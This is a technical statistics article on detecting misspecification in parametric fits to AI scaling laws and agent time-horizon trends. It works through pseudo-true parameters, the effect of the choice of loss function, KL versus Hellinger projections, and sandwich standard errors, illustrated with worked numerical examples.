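# How to tell whether a parametric fit to an AI scaling trend is misspecified

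## The fits in question and the ways they can be wrong

A parametric fit summarizes a set of measurements with a formula that has a small, fixed number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Each choice of parameters gives one curve or probability distribution. The set of all of them is a parametric family, and fitting means choosing the member closest to the data. AI researchers fit such formulas to the losses of language models, to the success rates of AI agents on tasks of different lengths, and to the growth of capability over calendar time. They then use one constant from the fit, typically an exponent or a doubling time, to plan a training run or make a forecast.

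Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. By that definition, probably every formula in this field is misspecified. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats scaling laws as regularities that hold within one controlled family of experiments, and warns against reading them as universal physical laws. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a formula's error is large enough to spoil the constant that someone will rely on, rather than whether the formula is exactly true. The analyst also needs to check whether misspecification is the cause of the error, because quite different mistakes can make the constant just as wrong.

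### Three formulas and what rests on them

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average penalty for its predictions, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss at the end of training as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Most papers call the weights "parameters", but the fit has five separate parameters of its own, $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty, or added loss, from the network being finite, and the third is the penalty from training being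 finite. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these penalties, and the exponents set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. With $\alpha = 0.35$, making the network ten times larger multiplies the size penalty by $10^{-0.35} \approx 0.45$. A formula of this type, which predicts loss from size, data or compute, is called a scaling law.

The exponents decide how to spend a training budget. Training costs roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for a fixed $C$ a larger network has to make do with fewer tokens. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ and setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, and from that

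$$N_{opt} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{opt} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for $N_{opt}$ at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues later got 0.46 to 0.50 from three methods. If the compute budget grows 100-fold, an exponent of 0.73 implies a network about 29 times larger, while 0.50 implies one 10 times larger. Hoffmann's team tested the lower value by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

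Success on tasks needs a different curve. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\log h - \log t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

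$p(t)$ is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a skilled human time $t$. At $t = h$ it equals one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $s$ sets how sharply the probability falls as tasks get longer. (METR calls the slope $\beta$, but the loss formula already uses that letter.) Solving $p(t) = 0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/s}$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. With $s = 1$, an agent that completes half of two-hour tasks completes 80% of half-hour tasks.

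The horizons then become the data for another fit, a straight line of log capability against release date:

$$\log h = c + g\,\tau$$

with $\tau$ the model's release date, $c$ an intercept and $g$ the growth rate. The doubling time is $(\log 2)/g$. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues put it at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this line to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Their best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, about 6.5 doublings short of the target. Those doublings take 3.7 years at 207 days each, but about two and a half years at 143 days, the doubling time they estimated from 2024 models alone. They note that many frontier developers have committed to choosing their safeguards by measured capabilities. For a developer that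 wants safeguards in place before agents can do a month's work, the two doubling times give preparation times that differ by more than a year. One of the paper's main authors later cautioned, in a January note on limitations from METR (2026), that many readers overstate how precise the horizon measurements are.

### How the parameters get their values

A residual is an observed value minus the value the fit predicts, and least squares picks the parameters that minimise the sum of squared residuals. If each observation equals the curve plus Gaussian noise with constant standard deviation $\sigma$, a residual $r$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$. The log-likelihood of the whole data set is then a constant minus $\sum r^2/2\sigma^2$, so the parameters that minimise the sum of squares also maximise the likelihood. Interpreting a least-squares fit as maximum likelihood therefore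 means assuming Gaussian noise of constant size. Pass/fail results need a different assumption. METR treats each attempt as a coin toss that succeeds with probability $p(t)$, and maximises the likelihood of the observed results.

Squaring gives badly missed runs a great deal of weight. Hoffmann and colleagues instead minimised the Huber loss of the log-residual $z$, the log of the observed loss minus the log of the predicted loss:

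$$\text{Huber}_{\delta}(z) = \begin{cases} z^2/2 & \text{if } |z| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|z| - \delta/2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\delta = 0.001$. A small log-residual is nearly a relative error, so only runs that the formula predicts to within 0.1% fall into the quadratic part of the loss. Under least squares, a run that misses by 2% counts 100 times as much as one that misses by 0.2%, but under this Huber loss it counts only 13 times as much. The Huber loss also has its own noise model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chinchilla Scaling* that $\exp(-\text{Huber}_\delta(z))$ becomes a probability density once it is rescaled to integrate to one. This density has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

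The bootstrap estimates how much the fitted parameters would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random with replacement from their 240 training runs, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They refitted the formula to each sample and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the 4,000 estimates gives the standard error. But every refit uses the same formula, so a bootstrap interval doesn't account for error caused by the formula itself.

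### Six routes to a wrong parameter

The optimiser can stop early. The fitting loss for a sum of power laws has more than one local minimum, and a local search may converge to a poor one or stop before it reaches a good one. The optimiser stopped early in the third of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, the direct fit of $L(N,D)$, which implied about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20. In such a case, the functional form may be adequate even though the fitted coefficients are wrong.

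The data may not be enough to determine the parameter. Using a synthetic set of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found two fits with fitting losses within 1% of the best possible that differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predict for reaching a given loss at 300 times the training range. More runs, or runs over a wider range, might resolve the ambiguity, but a better optimiser would not. Long time horizons are hard to estimate for the same reason, because strong agents fail too few tasks to show where their success rate starts to fall. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

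A fit can be wrong because its inputs are wrong. Some researchers include the embedding weights (the table that turns tokens into vectors) in the parameter count $N$, and others leave them out. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and refitted several data sets. On one of these, leaving the embeddings out of $N$ produced substantially different laws, and the gap widened with scale. A uniform miscount would do little harm, since doubling every recorded $N$ would only multiply $A$ by $2^{\alpha}$ and leave the exponent unchanged. But embeddings are a larger share of small networks than of large ones, so leaving them out bends the curve. Measured task lengths have random errors instead. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

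The curve can have the wrong shape, for example when a power law omits the loss floor $E$. Suppose data are plentiful, the truth is $L = E + A/N^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 0.35$, and $A/N^{\alpha}$ makes up about 0.2 of a total loss of 2.0 over the range of the experiments. An analyst who fits $L = A/N^{\alpha}$, a straight line on log-log axes, will find an exponent near $0.35 \times 0.2/2.0 = 0.035$, a tenth of the real one, and it will keep falling as larger networks are added. More runs over the same range do not fix this, because the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the pseudo-true parameter, the value that brings the wrong family as close to the truth as possible.

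The noise model can be wrong even when the curve is right. Li and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of taking logs and fitting a straight line, because taking logs changes the distribution of the errors. A measurement error of 0.01 shifts the log of an excess loss (the loss above the floor) of 0.5 by only 0.02, but it shifts the log of an excess loss of 0.02 by 0.4 to 0.7, so the noisiest points have the most influence on the line. It is also doubtful that the attempts of METR's agents behave like independent coin tosses. METR reports that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third and fails every time on another third, whereas six independent tosses of a fair coin all match only 3% of the time. Kwa and colleagues partly allow for this by bootstrapping over families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

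The underlying process can also change between the data and the forecast, as when a developer runs out of high-quality text or moves to a different context length, to use Zhao's examples. The calendar trend may already be such a case. A doubling time of 207 days implies growth by a factor of 2.5 in nine months, but METR's January note puts growth over the nine months after the paper at about sixfold. The pace could have changed, but a straight line would also give too low a forecast if the trend had been bending upward all along.

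Of these faults, only the wrong shape and the wrong noise model are misspecification in the strict sense. An early stop, or a parameter that the data do not determine, can occur even when the formula is correct. Wrong inputs are a mixed case. The formula may hold for the true inputs but fail for the recorded ones, in which case the model of the recorded data is misspecified, but the remedy is to recount the inputs rather than change the formula. After a change of process, the fit can still be right for the period it covers, but it is a mistake to assume that its constants still apply afterward.

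### The order of checks

Several of these faults produce similar residuals, which largely determines the order in which to check for them. An unfinished optimisation or a miscounted input leaves patterned residuals like those from a wrong shape. Once new data arrive, a wrong shape also resembles a change of process. An analyst who checks the shape first may therefore invent a formula to explain residuals caused by a software setting.

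| Check, in order | Fault it can expose | Strict misspecification? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the optimiser from many points and tighten its stopping rule | Optimiser stopped early | No |
| Collect the near-optimal set (all settings that fit almost as well as the best) and compare their forecasts | Data do not pin the parameter down | No |
| Recount the inputs, then refit with other defensible counts | Input wrong | Only for the recorded data |
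| Plot residuals against each input, fit rival curves, predict held-out runs | Wrong shape | Yes |
| Compare the size and clustering of the residuals with the assumed noise | Wrong noise model | Yes |
| Fit the earlier data and predict the later | Process changed | No |

An analyst checking a time-horizon trend has to go through the list twice, first for the success curve and then for the calendar trend, because the curve supplies the trend's data. Outsiders often cannot begin such checks because papers leave out the fitting method or the code. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe how they fitted their curves and 19 include analysis code.

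A high $R^2$ does not replace any of these checks. $R^2$ is one minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared deviations of the data from their mean, so it compares the fit with a flat line. Two near-optimal fits have almost the same $R^2$ even if their forecasts differ widely, and a fit from an optimiser that stopped early can still be far better than a flat line. $R^2$ also can't show which noise model is right. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried Huber thresholds from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ and kept $10^{-3}$, which gave the best $R^2$. But $R^2$ is computed from sums of squares, so using it to compare thresholds applies the Gaussian standard that the Huber loss is meant to relax.

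A small invented example shows how little R² can reveal about a trend's shape and changes of pace. Suppose capability doubles $y = x + 0.1x^2$ times in $x$ years, so that growth speeds up steadily, and we measure it without noise once a year from year 0 to year 6. The best straight line is $y = -0.5 + 1.6x$, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. It implies a doubling time of 7.5 months, but the true doubling time at year 6 is about 5.5 months, and by year 9 the line's forecast is too low by a factor of nine. The residuals, in order, are 0.5, 0, −0.3, −0.4, −0.3, 0 and 0.5. The data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would for any trend that bends upward.

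## What a wrong model's parameters estimate

The straight line through the invented capability trend had a slope of 1.6 doublings a year. The true growth rate rose from 1.0 at the start to 2.2 at year 6, equalling 1.6 only at the midpoint. If the analyst had kept measuring until year 12, the slope would have been 2.2, and more precise measurements would not have changed either number. So the slope of a wrong line estimates a definite quantity, but that quantity depends on the years sampled as well as on the trend. The exponent in a wrong scaling law likewise depends on the range sampled.

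### Where maximum likelihood converges

Write $g(y)$ for the density of the process that generated the data and $f_\theta(y)$ for the model's density at parameter value $\theta$. (The letter $g$ stood for a growth rate earlier.) Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ with the highest average log-likelihood:

$$\ell_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(y_i)$$

For any fixed $\theta$, this is an average of independent draws of one random quantity, $\log f_\theta(Y)$. By the law of large numbers, it approaches the expected value of that quantity as $n$ grows. The data come from $g$, so the expectation is under $g$:

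$$\ell_n(\theta) \;\to\; E_g[\log f_\theta(Y)] = \int g(y)\,\log f_\theta(y)\,dy$$

This step works whether or not $g$ belongs to the family. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model is the average log-ratio of the two densities, also under the truth, and it splits into two integrals:

$$KL(g, f_\theta) = \int g(y)\log\frac{g(y)}{f_\theta(y)}\,dy = \int g(y)\log g(y)\,dy \;-\; \int g(y)\log f_\theta(y)\,dy$$

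The first integral does not depend on the model (Hansen 2019, lecture notes). The second is the limit of the average log-likelihood, so the $\theta$ that maximises that limit also minimises the divergence. This value, $\theta^*$, is the pseudo-true parameter. Statisticians call $f_{\theta^*}$ the projection of the truth onto the family, by analogy with the point on a plane closest to a point outside it.

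The divergence is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, $E_g[\log(f_\theta/g)]$ can't exceed $\log E_g[f_\theta/g]$, which is at most $\log 1 = 0$. The divergence is zero only when the two densities coincide. If the truth is in the family, $\theta^*$ is the true value. If it isn't, some divergence remains even at $\theta^*$. The maximised likelihood can rank two candidate models, but it can't show how far the better one is from the truth, because it also depends on the unknown constant $\int g \log g$.

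The order of the arguments matters, and papers differ on both the order and the notation. Hansen uses $f$ for the truth and $g$ for the model. Suppose half of a set of measurements cluster around −3 and half around 3, each half with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a single normal distribution. Minimising $KL(g, f_\theta)$ gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, wide enough to cover both clusters. The reversed divergence, $KL(f_\theta, g)$, averages over the model instead of the truth. Minimising it gives a distribution on one of the clusters, with mean 3 or −3 and a standard deviation near 1. Maximum likelihood for a normal distribution returns the sample mean and standard deviation, so it gives the first answer.

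For the maximiser to converge, the log-likelihood must converge uniformly over the range of $\theta$, not just at each separate $\theta$, and the divergence must have a single minimiser. Uniqueness fails when the model is not identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give the same distribution. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2025) gives an example with count data. The truth is a negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and variance 18, and the model is a mixture of two geometric distributions. The closest mixture is a single geometric distribution with parameter 0.2. Both components then have the same parameter, so every mixing weight from 0 to 1 gives the same distribution, and more data will not settle the weight. A scaling law with two power-law terms where one would do has the same problem.

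In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked whether the estimator still converges to a limit when the model is wrong, and whether that limit means anything. He combined earlier work on these questions in one framework. According to White, the statisticians Berk and Huber were the first to study convergence, independently of each other. Berk worked with Bayesian methods and mentioned the information-theoretic reading in passing. In 1967, Huber gave very general conditions under which the maximum-likelihood estimator converges even if the model is wrong. Akaike examined the link to information theory in a 1973 paper, *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (reprinted as Akaike, 1998). He proposed choosing the estimate with the greatest expected log-likelihood under the true density, and showed that this amounts to optimising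 Kullback and Leibler's measure of information.

White also warned that the limit may not be the right value for the parameter an analyst cares about. A wrong model can still estimate some parameters correctly. Harmon and Hoff (2018), in *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals*, fit a Poisson distribution to counts whose true distribution is negative binomial. The expected log-likelihood is $-\theta + E[Y]\log\theta$ plus a constant, which peaks at $\theta = E[Y]$, so the fit recovers the true mean. But a Poisson distribution's variance always equals its mean, so if the negative binomial had mean 4 and variance 18, the fit would put the variance at 4. The usual standard error relies on this wrong variance, and Harmon and Hoff discuss the sandwich covariance as the standard remedy.

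### In a regression, the target depends on the inputs

A scaling law is a regression: it predicts an output, loss, from inputs such as compute. Suppose the analyst fits a curve $f_\theta(x)$ by least squares, which is maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise of constant size. Up to constants, the expected log-likelihood is then minus the expected squared residual. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, splits that quantity in two. With $m(x)$ for the true mean of $Y$ at input $x$,

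$$E\big[(Y - f_\theta(X))^2\big] = E\big[(m(X) - f_\theta(X))^2\big] + E\big[\text{var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Only the first term depends on $\theta$, so least squares converges to the member of the family with the smallest squared gap from the true mean, averaged over the inputs. The estimated noise variance converges to the sum of both terms, which means the reported noise includes the curve's misfit.

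If the family contains $m$, the true parameters make the gap zero at every input, so they minimize the average gap however the inputs are distributed. Otherwise, the best-fitting parameters depend on the input distribution, even when the relation between $x$ and $y$ stays the same. In Ding's example, the truth is $y = x^2$ plus noise and the model is a straight line. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat, $y = 1/3$. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $y = -1/6 + x$. Between −1 and 0, the slope would be −1, by symmetry.

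For a straight line, one can say exactly what the slope averages. Integrating by parts turns the least-squares slope into a weighted mean of the local slopes $m'(x)$. For inputs spread evenly from $a$ to $b$, it is

$$\text{slope} = \int_a^b m'(x)\,w(x)\,dx, \qquad w(x) = \frac{6(x-a)(b-x)}{(b-a)^3}$$

A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, so a fitted exponent is a weighted mean of the local exponents. The weight is zero at both ends of the sampled range and highest in the middle, where it is 1.5 times its average. This is awkward because people mostly use the exponent to extrapolate past the upper end, where the local exponent gets no weight.

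*Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a regression parameter well specified, for a given relation between inputs and output, if it takes the same value under every acceptable distribution of the inputs. The slope of a least-squares line meets this definition exactly when the true mean of the output is linear in the input. The definition applies to one parameter at a time, which suits an analyst who needs only the exponent or the doubling time. The paper adds that in practice there are only degrees of misspecification.

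Textbook regression theory usually treats the inputs as given, regardless of how they were chosen. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it "perilous" to ignore their distribution when the model is wrong. In scaling experiments, the researcher chooses the inputs, usually with many small runs and few large ones. If the model is wrong, what the fitted exponent estimates depends partly on that choice.

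### A power law without its constant

Take a case where the truth is known. Let $C$ be training compute, as a multiple of the compute of the smallest run, and let the true loss be

$$L(C) = 1.8 + R, \qquad R = 1.2\,C^{-0.15}$$

An analyst who doesn't know about the constant 1.8 fits $L = kC^{-a}$. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no measurement noise, and the analyst draws the power law through the two ends of the range. The first run has a loss of 3.00, and the run at 100 times the compute has a loss of 2.40, so

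$$a = \frac{\log(3.00/2.40)}{\log 100} \approx 0.048$$

Another team fits only runs from 100 to 10,000 times the starting compute, where the loss falls from 2.40 to 2.10, and gets an exponent of 0.029. Neither estimate is close to the true exponent, 0.15. As in the earlier example of a missing floor, the local exponent (the slope of the true curve on log-log axes) is the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss, $R/L$. That share falls from 40% at the start to 14% at $C = 10{,}000$, so the local exponent falls from 0.06 to about 0.02.

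| Compute (multiple of the smallest run) | True loss | Power law through the first two decades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.68 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1.54 |

Within the sampled range, the power law is off by at most about 1.3%. At 10,000 times the starting compute, it predicts a loss of 1.92, but the true loss is 2.10. Past about 39,000 times, it predicts losses below 1.8, which no amount of compute can reach. The error is larger when the power law is used to estimate the compute needed for a given loss. It predicts that a loss of 2.0 requires 4,400 times the starting compute, but the true requirement is about 154,000 times, or 35 times as much.

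A least-squares line through five runs spaced evenly in log compute over the first hundredfold also has an exponent of 0.048, and it misses each run by at most 0.7%. If the measurement noise is around 1%, those residuals would look fine. Over the full 10,000-fold range, the largest miss is 2.3%. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) makes the general point that misspecification depends on the range of the inputs, and that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range. Good residuals over one hundredfold range of compute are therefore weak evidence that the model will fit the next hundredfold.

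The fitted exponent depends on the number of runs at each scale as well as the range of scales. Suppose two teams measure the same curve without error over the same range. The first trains eight models at $C = 1$, four at 10, two at 100, and one each at 1,000 and 10,000. A power law fitted to its log losses by least squares has an exponent of 0.0418. The second team reverses these numbers, with one model at the bottom and eight at the top, and gets an exponent of 0.0353.

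So two groups can publish different exponents even if neither made a mistake in the fit. *Models as Approximations I* describes the same problem in meta-analyses, where statisticians call differences in estimates across studies "parameter heterogeneity". The cause may simply be a wrong model fitted to different inputs. When the model has one input variable, a reader can check for this by comparing the ranges each study covered. With two, such as model size $N$ and training tokens $D$, checking is much harder. One group might train every model at a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, while another trains every size on every amount of data. Their papers could list identical ranges for $N$ and for $D$, and a reader couldn't tell from those ranges that the groups had sampled different combinations.

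### The loss function also chooses the target

Squared residuals of the raw loss, squared residuals of the log loss and the Huber loss correspond to different noise models, so each has its own closest curve. If the fitted curve had the correct form and the noise were symmetric around it on the scale of the fit, all three would recover the true exponent. Because the fitted curve omits the constant, they give different exponents even without noise. The table shows the exponent each gives for five runs, at $C = 1$, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In the last column, the largest run has a loss of 2.40 instead of 2.10.

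| What the fit minimises | Exponent from the true losses | Exponent if the largest run has loss 2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared raw residuals | 0.0397 | 0.0291 |
| Squared log-residuals | 0.0385 | 0.0270 |
| Huber loss of log-residuals, $\delta = 0.001$ | 0.0378 | 0.0378 |

Squaring the raw residuals gives extra weight to runs with high losses. These are the small runs, where the true curve is steepest on log-log axes, so the fitted exponent comes out higher. The differences in the first column are small, and an analyst with real data would probably not notice them.

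In the last column, one odd run lowers the squared-error exponents by more than a quarter but leaves the Huber exponent unchanged. The largest run already lay above the curve, in the linear part of the Huber loss, where a point's influence on the fit no longer depends on the size of its residual, so raising it further changes nothing. This is what the analyst wants if a hardware fault spoiled the run, but if losses really had stopped falling at that scale, the Huber exponent would not reflect the only evidence of it. The analyst can't tell from the data which happened, so someone has to inspect the run or repeat it.

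Skewed noise also makes the targets differ, even when the curve has the right shape. Minimizing squared log-residuals estimates the mean of the log loss. The Huber loss with a tiny $\delta$ is close to the absolute residual, so minimizing it estimates something near the median. If a few runs at every scale end with a loss that is too high by the same percentage, the mean and the median differ by a constant, which changes $k$ but not the exponent. If such failures become more common in large runs, the exponents differ too. Median regression is a case of quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the output instead of its mean. Kim and White's (2003) *Estimation, Inference, and Specification Testing for Possibly Misspecified Quantile Regression* shows that the parameter estimates of a misspecified linear quantile model converge to their own pseudo-true values.

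None of these choices makes up for the missing constant. Fitted to the five true losses, all three power laws predict a loss between 1.70 and 1.72 at a million times the starting compute, where the true loss is 1.95. Their agreement shouldn't reassure an analyst who tried all three as a robustness check, because they all omit the constant.

### The closest distribution can be unstable

Park and colleagues argue that the KL projection can be a bad target for estimation because, without strong conditions, a tiny change in the true distribution can move the projection a very long way.

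Their simplest example has two candidate models for a yes/no event, one with probability 0 and one with probability 1/2. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. The first candidate is closer in the ordinary sense, but it rules out something that can happen, which makes the log-ratio in the KL divergence infinite. The KL projection is therefore the model with probability 1/2. In 1,000 observations, though, the event will almost certainly not occur, and maximum likelihood will pick probability 0. The estimate would reach the KL projection only after the event had appeared in a sample.

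Another of their examples more closely resembles ordinary measurement. Nearly all the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but a small fraction $\epsilon$ comes from a narrow band around a distant value $a$. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean $\theta$. The KL projection matches the overall mean, so $\theta^* = \epsilon a$. If one value in 10,000 lies near a million, $\theta^*$ is 100, where there are no data. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of the distant values, in which case the estimate is close to 0.

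One remedy is to measure closeness differently. For two densities $p$ and $q$, the Hellinger distance $H$ compares their square roots:

$$H^2(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int\big(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\big)^2\,dy = 1 - \int\sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)}\,dy$$

The squared Hellinger distance $H^2$ can't exceed 1, so no single region can dominate it. In the contaminated example, $H^2$ between the truth and the normal distribution centred on 0 is about 0.00005, while for the one centred on 100 it is nearly 1. The Hellinger projection therefore stays at the bulk of the data, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it tends to the uncontaminated distribution. Park and colleagues recommend the Hellinger distance or the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) for such problems. They also study a family of density power divergences, which runs from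 KL at one setting to the integrated squared difference of the densities at another. Between those settings, the fit gives less weight to observations where the model's density is low.

Using a different distance doesn't always help. In another example from the paper, the candidates have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 and the true probability is slightly above 1/2. The projection is 3/4, yet 1/4 fits better in about half of all samples. The two candidates are nearly tied in KL divergence, and they are nearly tied in Hellinger distance too. Park and colleagues keep the KL target in this case and change how they build the confidence set.

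The robust distances also have drawbacks. Exact tests of which candidate is closer in Hellinger or total variation distance can require strong assumptions. The paper's alternative uses approximate tests, and its confidence sets are guaranteed only to include some distribution whose distance from the truth is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. This guarantee does not generally extend to quantities computed from the distribution, such as its mean, which is a serious limitation for someone who wants an interval around an exponent.

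The KL target can also be defended, most strongly in forecasting. A forecast that gives probability zero to something that then happens has failed badly, so an unbounded penalty is appropriate. How much the instability matters also depends on the model. With METR's logistic curve, a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour, the predicted chance of success on a 100-hour task is about 1%. If a scoring error records a success there, the log-likelihood penalty is 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a task at the horizon. The error does some harm to the fit, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the task length. Under a Gaussian model it grows with the square of the residual, so one bad record can distort a least-squares fit to losses more severely.

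### When the pseudo-true value is worth having

Harmon and Hoff give two reasons to estimate a pseudo-true parameter anyway. The first is that it may be the quantity of interest, as when a researcher wants the linear association between two variables without claiming that the relation is linear. The second is that a parametric model makes better use of limited data, because methods with fewer assumptions tend to give wider intervals. This second reason is somewhat persuasive for scaling laws, where a data set may have only a few dozen expensive runs.

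In the example with the missing constant, an exponent of 0.048 means that the loss fell by about 10.5% for each tenfold increase in compute. The true falls were 11.7% over the first tenfold increase and 9.4% over the second, so the exponent describes those runs well enough. An analyst can also use it to compare two training methods, provided both groups of runs used the same amounts of compute and were fitted with the same loss function. Otherwise a method can look worse only because it was tested at larger scales. A team that saw 0.048 for one method on small runs and 0.029 for another on large ones might conclude that the second scales badly, when both methods could lie on the same curve.

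Even a fair comparison is valid only for the range that was sampled. Suppose a rival method has true loss $1.9 + 1.1\,C^{-0.2}$. It starts at the same loss of 3.00 and reaches 2.34 at $C = 100$, so its fitted exponent is 0.054, and it is the better method at every scale tested after the first. But because its floor is higher, the original method overtakes it somewhat above 100,000 times the starting compute and stays ahead. A developer who chose the rival for a run beyond that point because of its exponent would end up with a higher loss.

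Short extrapolations are less risky. In the same example, the power law fitted to the first hundredfold of compute predicts a loss 0.8% too low at twice the largest sampled compute, 3.5% too low at 10 times, and 8.5% too low at 100 times. These percentages make the power law look more accurate than it is, because the developer is paying for an improvement in loss, and most of the loss is a constant that the next run can't remove. Going from 100 to 1,000 times the starting compute, the power law predicts an improvement of 0.25 and the true one is 0.18, so a 3.5% error in the loss is an error of more than 40% in the improvement.

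## Standard errors and formal tests under misspecification

The pseudo-true exponent is a fixed number that an analyst can only estimate from a limited set of runs. The standard error is the standard deviation of that estimate across many hypothetical repetitions of the whole experiment. A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Most software computes the standard error with a formula that is valid only if the model is right. When the model is wrong, the interval can be much too narrow, even as an interval for the pseudo-true value. The sandwich covariance corrects the width, at least in large samples, but does not change the estimate.

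### Deriving the sandwich

The score of an observation is the derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, $u(y,\theta) = \partial \log f_\theta(y)/\partial\theta$. The pseudo-true value $\theta^*$ maximises the expected log-likelihood, so the expected score there is zero. At the estimate $\hat\theta$ the scores in the sample average exactly zero, provided the optimiser reached the maximum. Expanding that average around $\theta^*$ gives

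$$0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u(y_i,\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u(y_i,\theta^*) - A\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$$

where $A$ is the expected negative Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. ($A$ and $B$ in this section are matrices, not the coefficients of the loss formula.) Solving for the error of the estimate,

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx A^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u(y_i,\theta^*)$$

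If the observations are independent and each score has variance $B = E_g[u\,u^\top]$, the average of $n$ scores has variance $B/n$, and therefore

$$\text{var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,A^{-1}BA^{-1}$$

In the sandwich formula, $B$ sits between two copies of $A^{-1}$. $A$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, and $B$ measures how much the scores vary across observations. Analysts estimate both with sample averages at $\hat\theta$. Harmon and Hoff point out that this relies on three approximations: the average score is close to normal, the sample version of $B$ is close to the true one, and $\hat\theta$ is close to $\theta^*$. All three can be poor with few observations.

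When the model is right, $A$ and $B$ are equal. Any density integrates to one, so differentiating $\int f_\theta\,dy = 1$ once gives $\int u f_\theta\,dy = 0$. Differentiating again gives

$$\int \frac{\partial u}{\partial\theta^\top}\,f_\theta\,dy + \int u\,u^\top f_\theta\,dy = 0$$

If the data really come from $f_{\theta^*}$, the first integral at $\theta^*$ is $-A$ and the second is $B$, so $A = B$. This is the information matrix equality. The sandwich then reduces to $A^{-1}/n$, the inverse of the Fisher information, which is what most software reports. If the data come from some other density $g$, the averages in $A$ and $B$ are taken under $g$ while the identity holds under $f_\theta$, so the two matrices need not be equal.

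### A noise level three times too small

Suppose an analyst trains the same model 25 times with different random seeds and wants to estimate the mean final loss, $\mu$. The analyst assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the true standard deviation is 0.03. The score of one run is $(y-\mu)/0.01^2$. The negative derivative of the score is $1/0.01^2$, so $A = 10{,}000$. The variance of the score is $0.03^2/0.01^4$, so $B = 90{,}000$.

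The usual formula gives a variance of $A^{-1}/25$ and a standard error of 0.002. The sandwich formula gives a variance of $(90{,}000/10{,}000^2)/25 = 0.0009/25$ and a standard error of 0.006, which is correct because $0.03/\sqrt{25} = 0.006$. The usual 95% interval is a third as wide as it should be and would contain the true mean only about 49% of the time.

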